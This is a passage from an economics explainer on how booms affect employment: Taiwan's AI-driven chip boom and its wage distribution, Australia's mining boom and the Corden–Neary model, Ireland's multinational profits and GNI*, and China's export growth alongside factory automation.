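But the boom has not brought a surge in employment. Annual figures from Taiwan's Ministry of Labor show manufacturing employment reaching 3.066 million in 2019 and then falling every year, to 2.987 million in 2025. Total employment grew by 31,000 in 2025, or 0.3%. In October 2026, services gained 28,000 workers while industry and manufacturing lost about 29,000, according to 張 (2026), in *主計總處統計10月失業率3.35% 創26年來同期新低*. (The loss may be overstated, since Taiwanese statistics normally count manufacturing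 as part of industry.)

Taiwan's employment elasticity is probably lower than Korea's. With GDP growth of 13.28%, Taiwan would need about 170,000 more workers in 2026 to reach an elasticity of even 0.11, and it has not added that many in a year since 2011. If employment grew by 0.5%, nearly twice as fast as in 2025, the elasticity would be 0.04.

Taiwan looks worse than Korea by this measure mainly because its growth rate is so high, but it also has few idle workers left. Unemployment was 3.35% in October, the lowest for that month in 26 years, and 59.63% of adults were working or looking for work, the highest October figure in 37 years, according to SETN's *失業率降至3.35%創26年新低 勞參率衝37年高* (2026). Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 was 11.46%. A wider supply chain seems to have given Taiwan more chip-related jobs before the boom, but the official figures show no sign that it makes employment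 grow faster during one. Even the gains in output are concentrated among AI-related suppliers, according to the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research in EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026).

### Seven in ten below average

The theory in the 100-worker example predicts that a boom will raise pay in an economy with few idle workers, provided that the money reaches local businesses. This appears to have begun in Taiwan, where the average regular monthly wage was NT$48,706 (about $1,510) in the first quarter of 2026, 2.69% more than a year earlier. But 69.95% of earners received less than the average, the highest proportion on record. The median wage in March was NT$39,220.

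Average pay can rise even when most workers' pay stays the same. Suppose six workers earn 30 each, three earn 50 and one earns 120. The average is 45, and six of the ten earn less than that. If the top earner's pay rises to 180 and nobody else gets a raise, the average rises by 13%, to 51. Nine of the ten workers then earn less than the average, including the three who earn 50.

The same example shows that the 69.95% does not by itself mean that most workers are getting poorer. The three workers on 50 are no poorer than before, and most people will always earn less than the average where a few earn a great deal. The Korea Times concludes that more Taiwanese are "relatively worse off", which is fair as a claim about relative pay. Comparing the median wage with prices is a better way to tell whether ordinary workers are getting poorer. Consumer prices in Taiwan rose by 2.73% in the year to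 September, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output* (2026), so wage growth at the first-quarter rate would leave the average worker with no gain in real terms.

In Taiwan, makers of electronic components paid an average regular wage of NT$57,710 a month in the first quarter, while hotels and restaurants paid NT$34,524. The gap over a whole year is probably wider, because the regular wage excludes annual bonuses and profit sharing. TSMC's board approved NT$206 billion of those for 2025, 46.6% more than the year before. Pay in Korea varies even more around the average. Divided equally among everyone employed there, the 55 trillion won of extra pay would come to about 1.9 million won each, but an SK hynix employee may receive 300 times that and a restaurant worker nothing.

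Taiwan's debate over sharing the gains from chips is also about who owns chip stocks. A 60-year-old in Taipei told The Korea Times that buying them early would have been a way to benefit from the boom, but only for people who already had money. The richest fifth of Taiwanese households had 66.9 times the average wealth of the poorest fifth in 2021, compared with 16.8 times in 1991. The two surveys used different methods, and both came before the AI boom, so the boom did not create that gap. But when chip stocks rose, a minority of households already held most of the wealth that could be used to buy them.

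## Australia: how a mining boom changed jobs outside mining

Australia's mining companies spent heavily on new mines during their boom, whereas South Korea's chipmakers have so far saved most of their windfall. Australian households also had more to spend. In the decade to 2013, the world price of Australia's mining exports more than tripled, largely because its trading partners in Asia were growing fast. *The Effect of the Mining Boom on the Australian Economy* (Downes, Hanslow and Tulip, 2014) reports that mining investment rose from 2% of GDP to 8%.

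Few Australians work in mining. In 2011/12, near the height of the boom, the industry provided 2¼% of jobs and about 9¾% of value added, according to Rayner and Bishop (2013), *Industry Dimensions of the Resource Boom*. The proportions have hardly changed since. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, counted 314,500 mining workers in February 2026, or 2.1% of the workforce. Mining accounts for 9.9% of output and resources for 57.4% of exports, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Composition of the Australian Economy* (2026). Those exports earned about A$405 billion in 2025–26, including A$117 billion from iron ore, according to the Office of the Chief Economist's *Resources and energy quarterly* (2026).

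As in Korea, the industry's income can change a great deal with little effect on how many people it employs. Mining's share of output fell by almost a fifth from the 12.2% in the Reserve Bank's figures of a year earlier, probably because of prices, while the number of miners rose by 0.7%.

### Building a mine and running one

A mining company needs many people to build a mine and far fewer to run it. In a study published by the Reserve Bank, Rayner and Bishop used input–output tables to estimate how many jobs depended on each activity. They calculated the share of each industry's value added that came from demand for resources or from investment in resource projects, and assigned the same share of the industry's workers to what they call the resource economy. For example, 9% of value added in business services came from these sources in 2011/12, so they assigned 9% of the industry's workers,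 or 210,000 people, to the resource economy.

By this method, Rayner and Bishop found that the resource economy employed 9¾% of Australian workers. Extraction, in which they include some smelting and refining, employed 3¼%. Among the supporting industries, business services accounted for 1¾%, construction 1½%, other manufacturing 1¼%, and transport and storage ¾%. The supporting industries together employed about twice as many workers as extraction but produced only 6½% of national value added, compared with 11½% for extraction.

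The resource economy's share of employment doubled after the mid-2000s. About two-fifths of the increase came from investment projects, only a quarter from extraction, and the rest from firms that serve working mines, for example by moving ore to port or supplying power.

The investment jobs were temporary because builders leave when they finish a mine. Rayner and Bishop expected the supporting industries' share of employment to fall after investment peaked, while extraction's share would keep rising as new mines opened. Extraction's share may have risen for a while, but mining's share of jobs was slightly lower in early 2026 than in 2011/12.

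Some of the construction work took place overseas, where yards built the platforms and processing plants for several large gas projects. Ships then towed them to sites off Australia's west coast. Downes and colleagues cite an estimate that imports would reach about 45% of mining investment by 2014/15.

The job estimates also assume that a worker adds the same value whether the customer is a mine or anyone else. Rayner and Bishop doubt this for construction, because resource projects use more capital per worker than housebuilding does. Their estimate of construction jobs may therefore be too high. Like the job counts for European exports, the method omits induced and displaced jobs. Estimating those requires a model of the whole economy.

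### The Corden–Neary model

The usual starting point is the model of Dutch disease in *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982). The term comes from the effect of natural gas on manufacturing in the Netherlands.

The model has three industries: energy, manufacturing and services. Mining can replace energy. World markets set the prices of energy and manufactured goods. People can buy services only within the country, so the price of services adjusts until supply equals demand. In the simplest version, workers can change industries but capital can't, and wages adjust until everyone has a job.

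The real exchange rate in this model is the price of services relative to the price of traded goods. It can rise because the price of services goes up, or because the currency strengthens and makes traded goods cheaper at home. Economists call both kinds of rise a real appreciation. In Australia, most of the appreciation came from a stronger currency.

If the world price of energy rises, energy companies can afford to pay more for workers, so they hire people away from manufacturing and services, and wages rise across the economy. Corden and Neary call this the resource-movement effect. With fewer workers, manufacturers produce less. Service firms do too, which raises the price of services.

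The country is also richer, and its people spend some of the extra income, which is called the spending effect. They can import more manufactured goods at the world price, but only local firms can provide more services. The price of services rises, and service firms offer higher wages to attract workers. As in the 100-worker economy, manufacturers have to match those wages without getting higher prices, so they shrink further.

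| | Resource-movement effect | Spending effect | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Manufacturing output and jobs | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Service output and jobs | Fall | Rise | Either |
| What a wage buys in traded goods | More | More | More |
| What a wage buys in services | More | Less | Either |

A wage buys fewer services under the spending effect because service firms add workers to a fixed amount of capital. Each extra worker adds less output than the last, so firms hire only if the price of services rises by more than the wage. Whether workers are better off depends on how much of their pay they spend on traded goods.

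An industry with few workers affects jobs elsewhere mainly through the spending of the income it earns. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers. Twenty are miners, who together add 110 in value, and the other 980 add 1 each, so mining has 2% of the jobs and about 10% of the income, roughly as in Australia. Then the price of ore doubles. Even if the mines hire 50% more miners, they take only 10 people from other employers. But the higher price raises national income by 110, and if residents spend half of that on services, they create demand for 55 more service workers at the old prices.

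If foreigners own most of the mine and take 80% of the gain home untaxed, residents keep only 22 and spend 11 of it on services. The spending effect is then hardly larger than the effect of the mine's own hiring.

Corden and Neary also found an exception to the decline of manufacturing, which can arise over a longer period, when capital can move between manufacturing and services. If manufacturing uses more capital per worker than services, it can grow when workers leave for the mines, because the rest of the economy then has the same capital but fewer workers and shifts towards the industry that needs fewer workers. The spending effect still makes manufacturing shrink. The exception therefore does little to help manufacturers in a country like Australia, where mines take so few workers from them.

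The basic model assumes full employment, as standard trade models do, so it cannot show a boom reducing unemployment. Corden and Neary also briefly consider what happens if rigid wages have left some people out of work. The growing industry can then hire unemployed people instead of taking workers from other firms, so the resource-movement effect disappears while the spending effect remains. Australia was somewhere between these two cases.

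### Australia without the boom

Downes and colleagues estimated the boom's effects by modelling what would have happened without it. Their model of the Australian economy, AUS-M, uses equations based mainly on past data. They first ran it to reproduce the country's history up to mid-2013, then removed the boom in three steps.

They first kept the trend growth of world industrial production at its 2002 rate, which left production 13% lower by 2013, though the scenario still included the global financial crisis. This reduced commodity prices by about 40%. They then cut mineral prices by another 25%, to their 1985–2000 average. Even at those prices, mining investment surged in the model, partly because companies had found new deposits and new ways to extract gas. Finally, they removed the investment that prices and economic conditions could not explain.

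The difference between the two histories is their estimate of the boom's effect.

| Estimated effect of the boom in 2013 | |
|---|---|
| Real household disposable income per person | +13% |
| Real wages | +6% |
| Real GDP | +6% |
| Employment | +3% |
| Population | +1% |
| Unemployment rate | −1¼ percentage points |
| Real exchange rate | +44% |
| Manufacturing output | −5% |
| Manufacturing employment | −9% |

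Total employment rose by more than the entire mining workforce, so most of the extra jobs must have been in other industries. About a third of the gain corresponds to the larger population, and somewhat more than a third to the fall in unemployment. The rest presumably came from people who would not otherwise have looked for work.

Household income rose by much more than employment. Higher export prices meant the country's output could buy about 6% more abroad, and the volume of output rose by another 6%. Households also paid lower average tax rates and earned more from property and shares.

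These estimates imply an employment elasticity of 0.5 for Australia, compared with 0.11 in KDI's forecast for South Korea. The comparison is loose because the Australian figure is the cumulative effect of a decade, while the Korean one compares two successive years. The booms also differ, since Korea's is mostly a rise in prices so far and Australia's included years of construction.

Rayner and Bishop's 9¾% is compatible with this 3% because it includes everyone who worked for the resource economy, even those who would have done so without a boom. Many of the workers it counts would otherwise have had other jobs. Downes and colleagues include the effects of household spending and the exchange rate, which they believe were larger than the direct effects of mining's demand on its suppliers.

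Much of the spending went abroad. Australians bought about 30% more motor vehicles and 25% more durable goods than they would have without the boom, because they had more money and the strong dollar made imports cheaper. They also wanted more housing, but builders could not supply it quickly, so rents rose. After 2009, higher interest rates discouraged housebuilding and made the shortage worse.

Agriculture lost more than any other industry. Farmers sell much of their output abroad at world prices, so a stronger Australian dollar reduced their earnings in local currency, while they gained little from extra spending by Australians. Their exports were about 20% lower after a decade. Service exports also fell, and tourism and air travel seem to have suffered in particular.

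The mining boom hurt Australian manufacturers through the high exchange rate, but it also brought some of them orders for mining equipment and building materials. These orders offset part of the damage, and the loss of manufacturing output was only 5% in 2013. Downes and colleagues projected that the loss would reach 13% by 2016 and continue to grow, because the orders would disappear as construction wound down while the exchange rate remained high. Jobs fell faster than output because manufacturers were getting lower prices for their goods, which made each worker more expensive relative to the value of what they produced.

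The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Downes and colleagues raised the terms of trade by 10% in both AUS-M and the Monash model, which covers Australia's regions and industries in more detail. GDP rose by 2% in each model and the real exchange rate rose by 8% or 9%, but manufacturing output fell by 5% in AUS-M and 2% in the Monash model.

### Does manufacturing come back?

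Factories that close during a mining boom may not reopen when it ends. According to this objection, manufacturers learn by producing, and neighbouring firms learn from them. If a boom drives some manufacturers out of business, the country loses that knowledge, its remaining factories become less productive than they would have been, and the country is poorer in the long run. Cross-country studies by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner seemed to support this, since countries with large resource exports grew more slowly.

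Allcott and Keniston (2014), in *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?*, tested each step of the argument in the United States. They estimated how much oil and gas each county had in 1960, including deposits not yet discovered, and combined these estimates with confidential census records of individual factories. They compared counties with more and less oil and gas through the boom of the 1970s and early 1980s, the bust that followed, and a second boom in the 2000s.

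Wages rose in the oil and gas counties during booms, as the theory predicts, but manufacturing employment rose too. When national oil and gas employment grew by a factor of about 2.7, manufacturing employment grew by 2.9% more in counties with one standard deviation more oil and gas. The growth came from factories that sold to local customers or did business with the oil industry. Factories whose goods are easier to transport cut jobs, as Corden and Neary would expect.

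Allcott and Keniston found no decline in productivity in these shrinking industries, although there should have been one if the objection were right. They measured productivity as revenue relative to the labour, capital and materials used. With 90% confidence, they could rule out a loss of more than 0.39% in any census year in counties with one standard deviation more oil and gas. Employment in these industries recovered during the 1990s. By 1997, the earlier boom and bust had left no significant difference in productivity, wages, population or manufacturing employment in the counties with more oil and gas.

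This is good evidence that a boom can shrink factories temporarily without making them less productive, but it is weaker evidence about Australia. American counties share a currency, so a local boom raises the wages their factories pay but not the exchange rate they face. Earnings per worker were only 2.3% higher from 2007 to 2014 in counties with one standard deviation more oil and gas. Australia's real exchange rate was 44% higher in 2013 than it would have been without the boom, enough to close some factories that could survive slightly higher wages. Allcott and Keniston also acknowledge that firms may learn from others across the country, which a comparison of counties would miss.

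The later history of Australian manufacturing does not settle the matter either. Manufacturing made up only 5.7% of Australia's output in early 2026, but its share had been falling for decades before the boom. Downes and colleagues consider the boom's contribution small compared with that earlier decline, so many of the factories that closed might have closed without the boom.

### Ownership, migration and the dollar

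The estimate that the mining boom raised Australian household income by 13% depends on who received the profits, and other countries should not expect the same gain. One estimate, based on a sample of company reports, put foreign ownership of Australian mining at around 80%. But Australians also own mines abroad, partly through their retirement funds, and those mines earned more as world prices rose. Australia's foreign mining assets were worth about 11% of GDP, compared with about 21% for foreigners' claims on Australian mines.

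The AUS-M model doesn't track who owns each industry. It assumes that higher mineral prices increase payments to foreigners only moderately, by much less than 80% foreign ownership would suggest. Downes and colleagues defend this assumption as reasonable but say the question needs better data. If more of the profit left the country than they assume, their estimate of the gain in income is probably too high.

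Foreign ownership does less harm to local incomes during construction, when a foreign company pays Australian builders and engineers. Once the mine is running, residents depend more on taxes and on any shares they own. Corden and Neary note that governments often collect much of the income from a boom, so the spending effect depends on what they do with it. Norway and Alaska have handled that money in two different ways.

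Skilled workers also migrated to Australia to fill mining jobs, and the strong currency and low unemployment attracted others. This let employers hire more people than they could have found at home, and probably kept wages from rising further. In a country that admits fewer migrants, the same boom might raise wages more and employment less. However, the estimate that the boom made the population 1% larger is partly an assumption. Migration had been surprisingly strong, and Downes and colleagues attributed this to the boom when they estimated what would have happened without it.

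The floating exchange rate spread the gains to people outside mining. Real wages rose mainly because imports became cheaper, so a nurse in Melbourne could buy more even if no mining company or mine worker spent money there. Cheaper imports also reduced inflation by about half a percentage point a year early in the boom. Later, as unemployment fell, inflation became a greater concern, and by 2013 interest rates were almost two percentage points higher than they would have been without the boom. A country with a fixed exchange rate would have to adjust more through local wages and prices.

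The boom still left some people worse off. Downes and colleagues name renters and workers in industries that compete with imports, while owners of property and mining shares did well. Full employment doesn't compensate someone who lost a good factory job and now pays higher rent. Australia is still close to full employment, with unemployment at 4.4% in June 2026, which the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2026) describes as "a little tight". But the median mining worker earns A$2,832 a week, compared with A$1,741 for the median Australian worker, and there are few mining jobs.

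## Ireland: output recorded at home and profits owned abroad

Foreign companies own an even larger share of Ireland's export industries than of Australia's mines. American firms such as Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly run large subsidiaries in Ireland, and a low tax rate of 12.5% on trading profits helped attract them. Some make medicines or medical devices, and others sell software and online services to customers in Europe and elsewhere. Foreign-owned companies made 92.5% of the 2024 exports by companies that Ireland's enterprise agencies support, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Annual Business Survey of Economic Impact (ABSEI) 2024*.

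Much of the income from these exports belongs to shareholders abroad, and some of it comes from patents that a multinational could hold almost anywhere. GDP is therefore a poor measure of what people in Ireland earn, and Irish statisticians also publish a measure that is little more than half as large as GDP.

### From GDP to GNI*

GDP covers everything produced in a country, whoever owns it. Gross national income (GNI) covers the income of residents, so statisticians start with GDP, subtract the profits, interest and wages that go to foreigners, and add what residents earn abroad. Ireland's GDP was €602 billion in 2025 and its GNI was €430 billion, according to *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results* from the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Most of the gap is profit from foreign-owned companies. This profit counts as foreign income even if the subsidiary never pays it out, because it belongs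 to the parent company.

GNI is still too high, because the profit that statisticians subtract is what remains after depreciation, the value that machines, patents and other assets lose each year. If a foreign-owned subsidiary sets aside €10 million of its earnings to cover the falling value of a patent, that €10 million stays in Irish GNI, though it belongs to the foreign owner. Modified gross national income, or GNI*, removes depreciation of this kind, along with the income of some companies that have little in Ireland except a headquarters. In 2025 it excluded:

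- €69.4 billion of depreciation on patents, other intellectual property and imported research
- €16.3 billion of income at companies that had moved their headquarters to Ireland
- €10.3 billion of depreciation on aircraft that leasing companies rent to airlines

That left €334 billion, or 55.4% of GDP, down from 57.2% in 2024.

### When a patent moves

Suppose a foreign-owned drug company employs 100 people in Ireland. It sells drugs for €100 million a year, buys supplies for €20 million and pays €60 million in royalties to a sister company abroad that owns the patent. Its workers earn €12 million, which leaves a profit of €8 million, on which it pays €1 million in tax. Royalties count as a purchase from another firm, so value added is €20 million, or €200,000 per worker.

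The parent company then transfers the patent to the Irish subsidiary, which no longer has to pay royalties. Value added rises to €80 million, or €800,000 per worker, although the same people are making the same drugs for the same pay. If the patent loses €36 million of its value each year, the taxable profit is €32 million and the tax is €4 million.

| € million a year | Patent held abroad | Patent held in Ireland |
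|---|---|---|
| Contribution to GDP | 20 | 80 |
| Profit owned abroad, after tax and depreciation | 7 | 28 |
| Contribution to GNI | 13 | 52 |
| Depreciation on the patent | 0 | 36 |
| Contribution to GNI* | 13 | 16 |

Ireland gains €3 million, all of it in tax. The company's labour share falls from 60% to 15% without any pay cuts or redundancies.

Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, when multinationals moved a large amount of intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, but employment grew by only a few per cent. The CSO's *Gross Value Added by Activity* (2026) separates industries that foreign-owned multinationals dominate, including drugs, electronics and software, from the rest of the economy. At 2024 prices, value added in the foreign-dominated industries rose by 78%, from €63.6 billion in 2014 to €113.5 billion in 2015, compared with 5% in the rest of the economy. The increase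 did not reverse the next year, since a patent keeps earning income wherever its owner holds it. By 2025 the foreign-dominated industries produced 50.4% of all value added.

A company can also raise Irish output by owning goods that other firms make abroad. Suppose an Irish subsidiary owns the design of a phone, buys €150 of components and pays an Asian factory €50 to assemble them. It then sells the phone in Germany for €500. The phone never enters Ireland, but statisticians record an export when ownership changes, so Ireland's accounts include €500 of exports and €300 of value added. The CSO calls this trade significant but says it makes up a minority of activity in the foreign-dominated industries.

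Some of the high productivity of Ireland's drug plants reflects real production, but it is hard to say how much. In the enterprise survey, foreign-owned makers of chemicals and drugs added €1.44 million of value per worker in 2024, nearly ten times the €149,000 added by foreign-owned makers of medical devices. But their average pay was only 46% higher, at €113,500 compared with €77,600. Drug plants may use better equipment, but such a large gap in value added with such a small gap in pay suggests that much of the value comes from patents.

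### Following one euro

The survey can also be used to trace where the foreign-owned companies' revenue goes. They sold €494 billion of goods and services in 2024, 96% of it abroad. The survey excludes international financial services and doesn't cover corporation tax, so the tax estimate below relies on *Corporation Tax* (2026), a report by Ireland's tax authority, Revenue. It uses the €21 billion that all foreign-owned multinationals outside finance owed for 2024. The estimate is probably a little too high, because some of those multinationals are not in the survey.

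| Where one euro of sales went in 2024 | Cents |
|---|---|
| Pay of workers in Ireland | 5.3 |
| Services bought in Ireland | 2.5 |
| Materials bought in Ireland | 1.0 |
| Irish corporation tax | 4.2 |
| Materials and services bought abroad | 28.9 |
| Royalties | 27.2 |
| Remaining profit and depreciation, mostly foreign-owned | 30.9 |

The figure for royalties is a residual, calculated by subtracting value added and the other purchases from sales. The department excludes royalties from its totals for services but apparently deducts them from value added.

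Ireland receives about 13 cents of the euro. Some of that leaves the country, because Irish suppliers import part of what they sell and some of them are foreign-owned. The national accounts give a similar result. The CSO's *Non-Financial Corporations (S.11)* attributes 58% of Ireland's GDP in 2024 to foreign-owned companies outside finance. Of their roughly €325 billion of value added, €44 billion was pay and €22 billion was tax, so about a fifth went to households and the government. The rest was €106 billion of depreciation and €153 billion of net profit.

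These companies used to spend more in Ireland relative to their value added. Those in the enterprise survey spent 49 cents on Irish pay and supplies for each euro of value added in 2000, and 22 cents in 2024. The ratio fell because value added grew almost sixfold, while spending in Ireland rose more slowly. The survey's figures imply that the companies' workforce still grew by about half over the same period, from 172,000 to 265,000.

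### More than 300,000 jobs

Ireland's exporters are much larger employers than South Korea's chipmakers or Australia's mines. IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investors, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that its client companies employed 312,468 people, around 11% of national employment.

The foreign-owned share of jobs is about a quarter if it includes every foreign-owned employer. The Irish Times' *Indian nationals were top earners in Irish-based companies in 2023* (2025) gives official figures of 618,700 people in foreign-owned companies in November 2024 and 1,877,800 in Irish-owned enterprises. Many of the additional jobs serve customers in Ireland, including the 196,000 that Revenue counts in foreign-owned wholesale and retail companies, so 11% is the better figure for exporters. Revenue's figure of 37% for foreign-owned multinationals covers only jobs at companies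 that file corporation tax returns, which excludes most of the public sector.

The foreign-owned companies pay well. American-owned companies had 9.0% of jobs and 17.1% of earnings in 2023, while Irish-owned employers had 74.9% of jobs and 65.2% of earnings, according to the CSO's *Proportion of Employments and Earnings by Irish and Foreign Owned Enterprises 2023* (2025). A job at an American-owned company therefore paid on average 2.2 times as much as one at an Irish-owned employer. But the CSO's *Employment and Earnings Insights by Nationality of Enterprise Ownership* (2025) found that 28.3% of jobs at foreign-owned companies paid less than €600 a week, compared with 44.5% at Irish-owned employers.

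Foreign-owned companies in Ireland added about 3,000 jobs in the year to November 2024, while Irish-owned employers added about 53,000. The multinationals may have helped to pay for some of those jobs through their purchases, their workers' spending and their taxes, but the employment figures do not measure this effect.

### Ten companies and half the tax

According to Revenue, companies paid €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, excluding back taxes from Apple, which lost a case in the EU's highest court in 2024. That was 5.5% of GDP but 9.9% of GNI*, which better shows how much the tax matters to Ireland. Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87% of it. The ten largest payers paid 56%, or 59% if companies in the same group count as one payer.

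Those ten companies had 28,331 jobs in Ireland, with average pay of €129,718. They paid about €657,000 in corporation tax per job, five times the average pay.

*More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026), published by the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's budget watchdog, estimates that three corporate groups paid about 46% of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024, and that two technology groups alone paid almost €11 billion. The estimates are rough because tax records are confidential. The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50% of State’s corporate tax in 2024* (2026) names the three groups.

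Payments from the largest companies can drop quickly. The ten largest payers of 2022 paid 16% less in 2023, though total receipts still rose because other companies paid more. A drug company that had been among the top three payers since 2017 seems to have fallen out of the top three in 2023 after its profits dropped.

The government also depends on these companies for other taxes. In *More than corporation tax* (2026), Cronin calculates that foreign-owned companies in manufacturing, technology and finance paid 28% of all taxes and social insurance in 2024, up from 16% in 2017. That includes income tax and social insurance on their workers' pay, and VAT. Cronin expects this revenue to be more stable than corporation tax, because companies that have spent decades building plants and offices are unlikely to leave quickly.

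### The Future Ireland Fund

The Irish government set up the Future Ireland Fund in 2024 to save some of the money for later costs, such as pensions and health care for an ageing population. The government plans to pay in 0.8% of GDP each year until 2035 and take nothing out before 2041. A state agency invests the money. As in the 100-worker economy, saving abroad creates no jobs at home now.

On 2025 figures, 0.8% of GDP is €4.8 billion, about 15% of that year's corporation tax. Cronin estimates that the government plans to save 13% of the tax between 2026 and 2030, and argues that it should save more. The rule sets saving as a share of GDP, so saving doesn't automatically rise with tax receipts. If a company's tax rate rose while its profits stayed the same, all the extra tax could go into the ordinary budget.

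That question matters now because the rate has risen. Under an international agreement, large multinationals must pay at least 15%, and Ireland began collecting the difference in 2026. Cronin cites an estimate that this could bring in another €5 billion over 2026 and 2027. Corporate tax receipts reached a record €10.8 billion in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026).

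The government has been spending much of the money. Net spending has grown by an average of 10% a year since 2022, according to Fiscal Council calculations reported in The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026). The Department of Finance regards some of the corporation tax as a windfall that will not last. Without that windfall, the budget would be €11 billion in deficit, The Irish Times reports in *Ireland’s economy increasingly built on shaky foundations* (2026). The spending spreads the gains more widely than the chip boom has so far done in South Korea, but it also makes teachers and nurses in Ireland partly dependent on the profits of a few American companies.

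### Tariffs, drug prices and American tax

The threat of American tariffs at first raised Ireland's GDP. At least one large drug company shipped extra goods to the United States in 2025 before the expected tariffs took effect. *Exports push GDP 18.5% higher in first half of 2025* (2025), from the broadcaster RTÉ, reports that exports rose by 40% in those six months while consumer spending rose by 3%. Some of the growth may last, because Ireland has become an important producer of the active ingredient in popular weight-loss and diabetes medicines.

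Output in the foreign-dominated industries then fell by 7.5% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the CSO's *Foreign and Domestic GVA* (2026), and rose by 11.2% in the second, according to the CSO's next figures. Output in the rest of the economy changed by only 0.1% and 0.7% in those quarters, so workers there would hardly have noticed the fall or the recovery.

Cronin thinks drug tariffs have become less of a danger because most large drug companies have made agreements with the Trump administration. The terms are confidential, but companies have reportedly promised to cut some American prices and invest more in the United States in return for a three-year delay in tariffs. The price cuts could still reduce the profits that Ireland taxes. At the end of 2025, Reuters (2025) reported that tariffs had not yet had a major impact and that employment at IDA Ireland's clients had risen by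 1.5%.

Changes to American tax law could do more damage. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a US tax and spending law passed in July 2025, sets a rate of about 14% from 2026 on much of the profit that companies earn in America from foreign customers. That is slightly below Ireland's new 15% rate, so American companies have less reason to keep their patents in Ireland. But moving patents can be expensive, and the largest taxpayers have long-established operations in Ireland.

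If multinationals moved their patents out of Ireland, the country would probably lose tax revenue before it lost many jobs at those companies. In the drug company example, moving the patent back abroad would cost Ireland €3 million a year in tax, but all 100 people would keep their jobs. Schools, hospitals and building firms could then lose jobs if the government had to cut spending that the tax had paid for.

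## China: rising exports and automated factories

Unlike the multinationals in Ireland, Chinese exporters started with goods that take many workers to make. China first exported footwear, furniture and consumer electronics, as the economist Gordon Hanson (2024) told a US commission, and later moved into laptops, solar panels, chips and electric vehicles. According to VoxEU, an economics site, export growth in the earlier period created about 12.2 million manufacturing jobs in China.

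China's goods exports are booming again, reaching 28.87 trillion yuan (about $4.2 trillion) in the first eleven months of 2026, 18.1% more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade hit 4.99 trillion yuan in November* (2026). The trade surplus reached $1.16 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China on cusp of record trade surplus as latest data top forecasts*. Another month at November's pace will take it past the 2025 record.

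Even so, total employment is falling. GDP grew by 5.0% in 2025 and output per worker by 6.1%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), which implies that employment fell by about 1%. That gives an employment elasticity of about −0.2, compared with the 0.11 that KDI forecasts for South Korea. Official industrial employment also fell in 2025, according to TrendForce's *China* (2026), but the series combines manufacturing with mining, utilities and construction, so it doesn't show how many of the lost jobs were in factories.

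### The same shoes with fewer workers

Rising wages should make it hard for a country to keep exporting labour-intensive goods. Suppose a pair of shoes takes two hours of work, and an hour of labour costs $6 in China and $3 in a poorer country. The labour for each pair then costs $12 in China and $6 in the poorer country, and the Chinese factory loses its customers.

Suppose the Chinese factory buys a machine that costs $2.50 for each pair it makes and cuts the work to half an hour. Each pair then costs $5.50 to make, and the factory can compete again with a quarter of the labour. The poorer country could buy the same machine. But if expensive credit, unreliable power and a lack of technicians raise the machine's cost there to $5 a pair, the shoes would cost $6.50, and the owner would do better to keep the workers.

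Automation is only one of three forces that change the number of workers behind a country's exports. The others are growth in output and a shift between industries. A short formula separates them:

L = Q × (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …)

- L is the number of workers.
- Q is total output at constant prices.
- s is each industry's share of that output.
- a is the number of workers each industry needs per unit of output.

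Suppose a country exports shoes and batteries. At first it makes 50 units of each, with 16 workers per unit of shoes and 4 per unit of batteries. Later it still makes 50 units of shoes but now makes 100 of batteries, and both industries need a quarter fewer workers per unit.

| | Output | Workers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1,000 | |
| Output grows, with the same mix and methods | 150 | 1,500 | +500 |
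| The mix shifts towards batteries | 150 | 1,200 | −300 |
| Each unit needs fewer workers | 150 | 900 | −300 |

Exports have risen by half and employment has fallen by a tenth. The shoe industry sells as much as before with 200 fewer workers, and battery makers have hired only 100 more. How many of the lost jobs are attributed to automation and how many to the shift toward batteries depends on which change is counted first. If automation is counted first, it accounts for 375 and the shift for 225.

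The first two forces are easy to see in Chinese statistics. Manufacturing output at larger firms rose by 6.4% in 2025, so those firms would have needed 6.4% more workers if nothing else had changed. Output rose by 11.5% in the car industry and 10.6% in electronics, but by only 3.0% in textiles. In 2026 exports of chips doubled and exports of lithium batteries rose by 39.4%, while exports of household appliances rose by 6.1%. Some of the growth in chip exports probably reflects the same price rise as in South Korea.

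### Two million robots

The third force is harder to measure. Robots are counted, but a factory can also save labour with better software or a better layout. Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, a fifth more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number in use had already passed two million in 2024, after doubling in three years, according to the federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025).

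Makers of electronics, cars, and metal goods and machinery installed 72% of the new robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Output is also growing fastest in electronics and cars, so someone who loses a job making toys has to look for work in industries that are reducing their need for workers. A Zeekr electric car plant in Ningbo had 500 robots when it opened and 820 four years later, according to The Star's *China has an army of robots on its side* (2025). Even a small workshop that makes ovens had invested in automated welding.

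The government has encouraged automation. Guangdong, the southern province at the centre of the export trade, promised to spend $150 billion on industrial robots and automation centres. Subsidies make machines cheaper relative to workers, so employers use more machines than wages alone would justify.

### Following workers in 127 counties

In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (2024), Giuntella, Lu and Wang estimated how robots affected Chinese workers between 2010 and 2016. They followed 7,098 people who had wage jobs outside farming, using a national survey that began in 127 counties and was repeated with the same people every two years.

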